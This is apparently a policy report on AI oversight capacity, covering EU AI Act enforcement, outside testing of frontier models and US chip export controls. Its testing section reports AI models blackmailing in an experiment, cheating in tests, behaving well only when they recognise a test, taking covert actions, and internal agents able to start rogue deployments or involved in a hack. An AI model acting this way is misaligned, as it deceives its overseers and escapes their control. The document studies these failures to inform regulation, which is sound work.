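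The Commission proposed in November 2025 to make the new start date depend on whether standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date for the first group. The final law uses fixed dates instead, which is probably better because companies help write the standards, and a conditional date would have given some of them a reason to work slowly. But if the standards are still missing in December 2027, the EU will again have to choose between applying the rules without them and postponing.

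Once the rules apply, they will avoid one of the main faults in New York City's hiring law. A company may decide that its system poses no significant risk and so isn't high-risk, even though it is meant for one of the listed uses. The company must then document that decision and register the system in an EU database. National authorities will at least have a list of exemptions to check, and they can ask to see the company's reasoning.

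### How short of staff the AI Office is

Stan counted 36 people in the unit that oversees the most advanced models when enforcement began. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Many of them may be the same people, because *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a *New York Times* figure of only about 40 people in the AI safety unit two months later. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the size of that unit.

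Few companies build the most advanced models, so 40 specialists may be enough to read their documents and ask good questions. The specialists would find it much harder to evaluate several models at once while developers keep releasing new ones. The office has opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other developers' models. It can also draw on outside help, including a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford. But part-time advisers cannot replace permanent investigators, and few people outside the AI companies know how to test a frontier model.

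With 160 staff in August 2026, the AI Office could probably have started evaluations sooner. It might still have begun by requesting documents, since Article 92 allows an evaluation of compliance only when the available information is insufficient. The lack of any announced penalty after four months is therefore weak evidence of a staff shortage. The postponement of the high-risk rules is stronger evidence of missing capacity, because the standards and authorities those rules needed were not ready by the EU's own deadlines.

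### Political pressure as a rival explanation

Some of the missing capacity may result from political choices. Governments that wanted strict enforcement could have named their authorities on time, and the Commission could have given the AI Office more staff. Under the digital omnibus, the office "shall be allocated adequate resources", but the normal budget process decides the amount. If leaders want weak enforcement, a small staff is a symptom of that preference, like the small budgets of treaty bodies that powerful governments have designed to fail.

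There is good evidence of such pressure. Uuk reports that the *New York Times* found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her colleagues had not decided whether to regulate more, because doing so could harm the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow. Large EU fines on American technology companies had also annoyed President Trump.

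The digital omnibus also loosened rules unrelated to the missing standards. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. The omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which determines whether AI in a product is high-risk, and moved most AI in machinery under separate machinery rules. A wish to reduce the burden on business explains these changes much better than a shortage of standards or regulators does.

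But political pressure does not fully explain the postponement. The same law banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and gave the AI Office its powers to inspect premises. It also kept the start date for enforcing the model rules, which affect the largest American developers most directly. If fear of Washington had been the main cause, the EU would probably have postponed those rules first. Instead it postponed the rules that depended on unfinished standards and national authorities.

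That comparison only moderately favours the capacity explanation. The high-risk rules also affect many European businesses, whose complaints may carry more weight in Brussels than those of American AI companies. The Commission also faces pressure to be stricter. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, criticised it for enforcing the Act too weakly after the hacks.

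The most plausible explanation is that delays in finishing standards and setting up authorities made it hard to start the high-risk rules on time, and that political pressure made the EU more willing to postpone them and loosen other rules. More staff in Brussels would have helped with the rules on AI models, but would not have finished the standards or made 19 governments notify their contact points.

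### Whether it is too early to judge

The AI Office had used its new powers for only four months by December 2026, so it is too early to say that enforcement of the rules on AI models has failed. Christoph compares it with enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, whose main duties for those platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened its first formal proceedings within months but imposed no fine until December 2025, when it fined the social network X €120 million.

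By that measure the AI Office has made a reasonable start. If it took as long to impose a fine, its first would come around the end of 2028. By then developers will probably have replaced today's models several times. A slow investigation can still deter later breaches, but it does little to reduce the risks from the model under investigation. For AI, how quickly the office can start an evaluation or obtain binding commitments may therefore matter more than how quickly it can impose a fine.

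The argument that it is too early to judge is weaker for the high-risk rules. Nobody can yet measure their effect on discrimination or product safety, because they do not yet apply. But the EU has already missed its original timetable for building the institutions they need, and people rejected by an automated hiring system in 2027 will not have the protection the Act originally provided for that year.

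Later events could show more clearly how far lack of capacity or political reluctance explains the problem. If the AI Office gains staff and begins evaluations, lack of capacity was probably a large part of it. If the office finds serious risks and the Commission still requires no changes, political reluctance becomes more likely. A second postponement of the high-risk rules in 2027 would be hard to blame on capacity if the standards were finished and the authorities were in place.

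## Outside testing of frontier models

The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model, but access is useful only if testers can answer regulators' questions. So far, government institutes and non-profits have done most of the outside testing, and developers have given them access voluntarily. These evaluators can often show that a model can do something dangerous. They find it much harder to show that a model lacks a dangerous skill, and harder still to show that it has the skill but would never use it.

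### What each level of access can show

Suppose an evaluator asks the public version of a model to break into a practice computer network, and it refuses. The model may lack the skill, or it may have the skill and be following its safety training. Testing a version without safeguards helps the evaluator tell which. It also shows what a criminal could get from the model by getting past the safeguards. The evaluator still needs the public version to find out how hard the safeguards are to get past.

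| Access | What it can help to establish | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Public version | That the model on sale can do a task, or gives biased answers | Whether a refusal hides a skill |
| Version without safeguards | What the model can do when it does not refuse | Whether the model held back, or the evaluator missed a better way to prompt it |
| Internal records, such as the model's written reasoning and logs of its use | How the developer uses and monitors the model, and whether the model cheated in tests | Whether the records are complete and the reasoning is honest |
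| Weights and training data | What goes on inside the model, and which behaviour came from training | Whether researchers are interpreting it correctly |

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, use a similar scale. They think that watching a model's behaviour is enough to check for bias or to show that it has a particular skill, but can't show that it has no hidden objective or tendency to deceive.

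Internal records helped METR test OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of the model's reasoning helped to establish that it was probably not underperforming on purpose, and also found that it had cheated many times. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, although an outsider has few ways to check such answers.

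Records also let an evaluator judge what a company has left out of its public documents. METR (2026) saw the five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions.

### Who lets the evaluators in

The UK's AI Security Institute tested more than 30 frontier models in 2024 and 2025. It relied on voluntary agreements with developers, as did METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI. A company can decline to renew such an agreement, and a government can change what its institute works on. In 2025 the UK changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name, and the US replaced its safety institute with a body that has a different name and remit. Seth and Sankarapu see these changes as part of a retreat from checking for catastrophic risks, though a new name is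 weak evidence about what an institute tests.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models, dated from March 2023 to September 2026. METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. Anyone can download the weights of these models, so METR could test them without permission.

METR gets most of its funding from donations and refuses those from employees of frontier AI companies. The companies do not pay METR, but they give it a large amount of free use of their models. A company that wanted to pressure METR would therefore have little influence over its budget but a great deal over its access to models.

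In February and March 2026, METR assessed the risk from AI agents that companies use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and supplied confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies could not veto the public report, an improvement on some earlier agreements, but they could remove confidential details about themselves. Until a company approved the first such detail for publication, it could also leave the exercise without METR telling anyone, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and then left.

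### Models that recognise a test

A good test result provides little information about a model that detects it is being tested. As Seth and Sankarapu point out, a model that hides a bad tendency throughout a test produces the same record as a model that never had it.

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) provides evidence that models may behave differently when they recognize a test. In its experiment, each model managed email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair, which gave the model material for blackmail. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 55% of the time when it wrote that it thought the situation was real, and 6.5% of the time when it wrote that it thought it was in a test. This comparison cannot prove that the belief caused the difference, because something else in a run may have affected both the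 belief and the behavior.

Schoen and colleagues (2025) found better evidence that awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, and its rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. They also showed that making models more aware of a test reduced covert behaviour, and making them less aware increased it. Part of o3's improvement may therefore have come from getting better at recognising tests. Both studies used models from 2025, so their figures may not hold for current ones.

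If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its developer may be as mistaken about it as everyone else. A regulator can fine a company for hiding a report, and an employee can leak one, but in this case there is no accurate report to disclose. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that even full access to a model's weights and training logs does not resolve this. That seems slightly too pessimistic, because researchers can use the weights to look for signs of deception inside the model, and records of ordinary use to see how it behaves when nobody is testing it.

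### What the laws assume

Seth and Sankarapu compared 21 legal and voluntary texts with the evidence that outside evaluators can obtain. For each text, they estimated how much access someone would need to check the claims it calls for, and compared this with the access evaluators routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. They rated a text green if evaluators already had enough access, amber if a special arrangement could close the gap, such as supervised work in a secure computing environment, and red if the necessary access was not in use at scale.

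No text was fully green. Sixteen were amber, and three were red: the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, California's SB 53, and SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. Singapore's AI Verify programme was partly green because it mostly covers properties that tests can measure, such as bias and robustness. A UN resolution got no rating.

Seth and Sankarapu's logical point about hidden objectives is sound, but their ratings are less solid, and fewer laws may depend on that point than the ratings suggest. They checked only four of the 21 texts against the original legal wording. They rated SB 53 red and South Korea's AI law amber, although they thought the two laws accepted the same kinds of evidence. They seem to have rated the laws differently because they read into SB 53 a duty to show that a model has no hidden objectives. The law contains no such duty, and an investigator with a company's documents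 could check much of what it does require. They also wrongly say that SB 53 dropped civil penalties.

They propose that laws should state what behavioural tests can and cannot establish, and require different evidence for claims about hidden objectives. They also want companies to let evaluators look inside models. One method is a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict, for example, whether the model is being deceptive. They cite an experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) in which such probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

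Those are good figures, but the probe would be harder to use if deception were rare. If one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, a probe checking 100,000 answers would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 honest ones. Roughly nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

Seth and Sankarapu propose combining the probe with two other checks. The evaluator would alter parts of the model to see which ones produce a behaviour, and would compare the model before and after safety training. The weights would stay in a sealed computing environment, and the evaluator would publish the result even if the checks failed. They think probes and smaller versions of the second check are feasible now for models with 7–70 billion weights, but the full set is not yet feasible for models with 405 billion or more.

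Their pilot also covers narrower claims than the ones that prompted it. It accepts only claims that an evaluator can settle with a set of examples, such as that a model refuses to help make biological weapons, so it excludes the claim that a model has no hidden objectives.

A regulator could avoid part of the problem by asking whether a developer's safeguards would contain a model with bad intentions. METR recommends analysing whether a developer's internal agents could get away with causing serious harm, which does not require proof of the agents' intentions. Seth and Sankarapu reply, correctly, that this answers a different question from theirs. But for agents that already work inside companies, the question about safeguards is probably more useful to answer first.

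### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

Evaluators are also finding it harder to measure what models can do. METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software-related tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

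A test can show the limit of a model's ability only if it includes tasks that the model fails. In January METR (2026) was already working on harder tasks, because it was running out of old ones that models still failed. Such tasks are expensive to prepare, since people have to attempt them first. If two people each spend 32 hours on each of 50 tasks, an evaluator has to pay for 3,200 hours of skilled work.

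The November update also included tasks that need judgement and that a computer cannot mark. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. These results suggest that models are weaker at judgement than at coding, but nobody can measure the difference as precisely as they can measure performance on coding tasks.

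Even the coding scores are imprecise. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, examined the uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. At METR's rate of growth, horizons increase by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months. The error would therefore matter little to a long-range forecast, but it could decide whether a model falls under a law that applies above a fixed horizon.

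The time-horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from three minutes to 30 minutes is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Test results can also differ greatly from results at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with OpenAI's and Google's figures for real work inside the companies. At a success rate of 80%, the benchmark estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Regulators should therefore be careful about inferring from a test score how much research a model can do alone. Test scores may be a better guide to hacking ability, because hacking has a clear measure of success and so resembles METR's tests more than most office work does.

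### Depending on the company's goodwill

After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had helped write Schoen and colleagues' study of covert behaviour.

In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Chan (2026) reports that OpenAI said an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not describe the violations. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI had told him he was dismissed for the way he communicated with METR. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure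 AI systems can still be monitored. The researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Both accounts may be partly true. A company has a legitimate interest in controlling who receives its secrets, while an evaluator learns more when staff can speak freely. Outsiders cannot tell which rule, if any, the researchers broke. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now be more careful about what they say to evaluators. California's SB 53 would not clearly protect them, because its whistleblower provisions cover reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, not conversations with a private group like METR.

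METR has been open about how its need for good relations with companies affects its work. In the spring assessment, it let companies exit silently partly to protect those relations, and it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. These may have been reasonable compromises, but they make the report less useful to a regulator deciding which company to investigate first.

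Anthropic's goodwill toward METR has survived at least one serious disagreement. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI research and said publicly that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was that Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its model, which METR thought provided little evidence. Anthropic still gave METR extensive access a few months later, for the October assessment of its research. That assessment was heavily redacted, but METR kept the right to tell readers about the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

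So a voluntary arrangement can produce real criticism, at least when the company wants to be seen as open. It offers much less protection against a company with something to hide, which could refuse to take part or mislead the evaluator. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR acknowledged that its methods at the time would not have held up against a developer who tried to game the review.

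### Who should do the testing

A public body with legal powers would depend less on goodwill. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where failures could be severe, the risks were uncertain, and the checks were intrusive or exposed sensitive information. They also did more in industries with a few large firms. Private auditors did most of the auditing of radio devices and company accounts, where there is far more to check and mistakes are less dangerous.

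Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in tests that need deep access to a model or concern critical risks such as threats to national security. Private auditors under public supervision could check how companies manage risk, most of their security, and their scores on standard benchmarks. They estimate that the public body for a jurisdiction the size of the US or EU may need hundreds of staff. Many would have to be technical specialists, who make up more than 70% of auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration. The AI Office has about 40 people in its AI safety unit.

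The study describes who audits each industry but does not measure how well the regimes work. Stein and colleagues assume that a regime is effective when its auditors suit the industry, so their nine cases cannot test that assumption. They also call their staffing estimate a rough approximation. They scaled it to an American industry worth $25 billion in 2024, and revenue is a poor guide to how much testing is needed when only a few companies build frontier models.

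The evidence is better on who should choose and pay the auditor. Duflo and colleagues (2013), whom Stein and colleagues cite, ran an experiment with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

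The experiment changed several things at once, and pollution is easier to measure than a model's intentions. Still, the result is a reason to doubt the White House agreement of September 2026, under which each AI company chooses and pays its own auditor. A central fund to pay auditors and random assignment of them could be added without a large new agency, although the small number of qualified evaluators would limit the choice.

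### Whether imperfect tests are worth having

A test can improve a decision without proving that a model is safe. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden objective. A test would expose such an objective 60% of the time and never accuses a harmless model. If the model passes, the probability falls to

0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 0.04

or about 4%. Now suppose a model with such an objective has an 80% chance of recognising the test and behaving well throughout. The test then exposes the objective only 12% of the time, and a pass lowers the probability only to about 9%. If the model always recognised the test, a pass would leave the probability at 10%. A failure would still be informative whenever it happened.

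Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are useful for many purposes, but worry that people will treat a pass as proof. A regulator who did so might let a company use a model with less monitoring. More modest wording in laws and reports would reduce this harm, which comes from the weight the regulator gives the test. Abandoning the tests would mean no longer finding failures, which are often the most useful results.

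METR's spring assessment was a useful but imperfect test. METR concluded that companies' internal agents could plausibly start small *rogue deployments*, meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could make these deployments highly robust against security and monitoring, but it expected them to become much better at this within months. METR had identified a danger closely related to the Hugging Face hack in July, though the hack was not quite the event it had described.

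In June, METR had also evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the hack. But a test of what a model can do does not show whether its developer can contain it. Deeper access might have let METR find the weakness in OpenAI's test environment. Even then, METR could have recommended a repair but not ordered one.

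## US export controls on AI chips

AI chips should be easier to oversee than frontier models, which outside testers usually need a developer's permission to examine, because chips are countable physical objects and companies use tens of thousands of them to train a leading model. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export its most powerful AI chips to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the purpose as limiting Chinese companies' access to the compute they need for frontier AI, both military and civilian.

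The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the export controls on AI chips. The controls are legally binding, and people who break them can go to prison. Even so, hundreds of thousands of restricted chips have probably reached China, and Chinese companies have legally rented chips in other countries.

### From the factory to the remote user

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, has them made in Taiwan. It sells many of them to manufacturers such as Supermicro, which build them into servers. The servers go to data centres, sometimes through distributors, and cloud companies rent computing time on them to users who may be in another country.

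| Stage | Where the US government can act | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells chips to a server manufacturer | Require a licence for certain chips or destinations | Where the servers go next |
| A manufacturer or distributor ships servers | Require a licence, inspect shipments, blacklist buyers | Front companies and false paperwork |
| A data centre installs the servers | Visit to check that they are there | Servers that leave after the visit |
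| A customer rents computing time | Since November 2026, require a licence for chips that will serve large Chinese customers | Customers who hide who owns them |

At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that people were smuggling servers containing Nvidia's chips into China. He said this happened further down the chain, and that it was hard to know the final users because "they're not my customers" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). That account serves Nvidia's interests, but a Justice Department official said there was no evidence of wrongdoing by the company.

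A single visit to a data centre cannot establish where the chips will go later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling, describes a broker known as William who arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the servers were properly installed, but Epoch AI counts 2,400 chips from the deal as smuggled.

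Renting access to export-controlled chips was generally lawful for years. The bureau advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing time over the internet was not an export, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model on chips in Malaysia that nobody could legally ship to Shanghai. This was a gap in the law's scope, so more inspectors would not have closed it.

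The bureau narrowed the gap on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use their chips to provide large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China, wherever the data centre is. Data centres that already did so have 90 days to get one. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly

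12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A group of 760 H100s running all year at 40% of their top speed would perform about 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the compute that makes a model a frontier model under California law. The threshold seems low enough to catch serious training. But it applies only to the total number of chips within one data centre or a linked group, so a developer that mainly wants to run finished models could stay below it by renting smaller amounts from several unconnected companies.

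### What may be sold to China

The limits on direct sales have changed repeatedly since 2022.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US requires a licence for the most powerful chips, and Nvidia designs slower ones for China |
| October 2023 | The US widens the controls |
| April 2025 | The US requires a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier limits |
| July 2025 | The US lifts the H20 restriction, and China then restricts imports of it |
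| January 2026 | The US begins considering licences for the H200, a much stronger chip, case by case |
| November 2026 | The US adds the rule on rented chips and requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand |

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped its presumption that it would refuse licences to export certain advanced AI chips to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely. IFP, a Washington think tank, estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips to China.

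By the end of May, the bureau had approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the bureau's head, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

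Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached China (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter ending in October and stopped without explaining why, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing had restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for its approval. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, because $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 chips at $25,000 each, roughly what H100s cost in one smuggling case.

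### How many chips smugglers moved

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from the cases that journalists and prosecutors have found. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, made the best-known early estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Its median estimate for 2024 was about 140,000 chips, with a range from the low tens of thousands to several hundred thousand.

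CNAS multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sold. Epoch AI later used a similar method, with ranges of 38–150 sellers and 204–12,000 chips per seller for 2024. The middle of those ranges, on a scale where equal steps multiply by equal amounts, is about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips. Some buyers arrange their own smuggling without these sellers. If the sellers handle 82% of the trade, the total is

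120,000 / 0.82 ≈ 146,000

The result is uncertain mainly because one seller may sell sixty times as many chips as another. Journalists found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024 but spoke to only some of them.

Epoch AI also collected public allegations that chips had been diverted from legitimate channels and converted the alleged quantities into *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s with the same computing capacity. The total is about 282,000, but two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for nearly 90% of it, and neither has been proved in court.

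Epoch AI estimated total smuggling from the known cases, which required guessing what share of smuggling is discovered. It chose a median of about 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. Suppose that chips equivalent to 150,000 H100s in the known cases reached China. If those cases are 80% of all smuggling, the total is about 190,000. If they are only 10%, it is 1.5 million. Most of the uncertainty in the estimate therefore comes from the share discovered, which nobody has measured.

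Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of all the compute in China. The range may be too narrow, because both estimates rely partly on the same news reports, and averaging them cancels out errors only if those errors are independent.

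Separate evidence from trade statistics makes the lowest estimates of smuggling less plausible. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, though the two countries may have classified some goods differently. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, also found that chips were still reaching China through Southeast Asia and through purchases by universities.

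### Prosecutions and the agency behind them

In the largest prosecution, the Justice Department has accused several Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which passed most of them on to China. According to the indictment, $510 million worth arrived there in April and May 2025. A smaller case, against a company called Hao Global, ended in a plea deal covering 1,776 H100s.

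Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. When Nvidia checked the company's data centres, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 may have gone to China or may have been somewhere else, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none were smuggled.

US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, and the Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation, according to Faisal's *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (2026). In November 2026 the Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List, a blacklist of buyers who need a licence for American goods and rarely get one. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the department cited a significant risk of diversion but did not say that any took place. Megaspeed says its business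 was lawful, as The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports.

The bureau is small for this work. In 2024 it had a budget of about $191 million for all American export controls, from chips to weapons parts, which is less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. In 2023 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for stricter controls, says the bureau lacks the resources to stop smuggling.

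Penalties look severe on paper, with up to 20 years in prison and civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction. But chips in China can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Suppose a smuggler buys $100 million of servers and sells them for $175 million, a gain of $75 million before costs. With a 25% chance of getting caught, the expected civil fine is at most

0.25 × $200 million = $50 million

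A smuggler who cared only about money would take that risk. Prison is a stronger deterrent, but mainly for people whom American courts can reach. Reselling the chips is legal in China, so sellers there have little to fear.

### Checking where a chip is

Officials could find missing chips much faster if they could check each one's location remotely. In the most discussed method, a trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with an internal secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the reply in advance.

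Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the distance *d* in kilometres satisfies

d ≤ 200 × t / 2

A round trip of 10 ms means that the chip is at most about 1,000 km away. If the chip needs at least 2 ms to sign the number, only 8 ms are left for travel, and the limit falls to 800 km. A slow network can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not nearer. Radio signals travel almost 300 km per millisecond, so an inspector who suspected a radio link would use a limit of 1,500 km for the 10 ms reply.

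A 10 ms reply to a server in Singapore is enough to show that a chip is not in China, since even Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 km away. The same reply to a server in Hanoi is of little use because the Chinese border is less than 200 km away. Officials would need a much faster reply there, or several servers in different places.

A location check cannot show who is using a chip or what for, so the chip's reply would look the same if a Chinese company were renting it. A chip that doesn't reply may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off or disconnected. And if somebody extracts the chip's secret key, another device near the server could answer in its place. Inspectors could still use location checks to decide which data centres to visit first.

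Nvidia has deployed software called Fleet Intelligence to help identify and locate chips, but customers can refuse it. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a mechanism of this kind for exported chips. In November 2026 it was one of three chip security bills that senators were considering adding to the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

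The semiconductor industry's trade group called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has not confirmed this, but its decision to deploy Fleet Intelligence suggests that at least part of what the bill requires is feasible.

How much the Chip Security Act would achieve depends on choices it leaves to the Commerce Department. The department's options include a timed signal, inspections, and statements by the companies themselves, though statements alone would not amount to verification. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, adds that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be unannounced, so an owner could move incriminating servers before a visit. The department would also have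 up to a year after the bill passed to impose the requirement.

*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the think tank CSIS, proposes checks that need no new technology. The government would certify distributors, require the use of approved shipping companies and replace paper shipping documents with digital ones. These measures would help most at the start of the supply chain, whereas location checks would help after a chip reached its first buyer.

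### What the controls achieved

Whether the controls failed depends on what they were supposed to do. CNAS (2023) thought smuggling should ideally stay at tens or hundreds of chips a year, well below what a single AI laboratory needs. By that standard the controls failed badly, since the median estimate of chips smuggled in 2024 is hundreds of times higher.

The export controls look much better if their aim was to keep China's total compute well below America's. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's supply at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or an eighth of the world's, including smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Even its highest estimate, 4.8 million, would be less than a quarter of the world total.

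Supporters credit the controls with much of this gap. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Chinese companies legally received about a million Nvidia chips in 2024, mostly versions slowed down to meet the American limits, while Huawei made only 200,000 of its competing chip. Without the limits, they would presumably have bought Nvidia's faster chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, partly because the controls restrict Huawei's access to foreign memory and manufacturing equipment.

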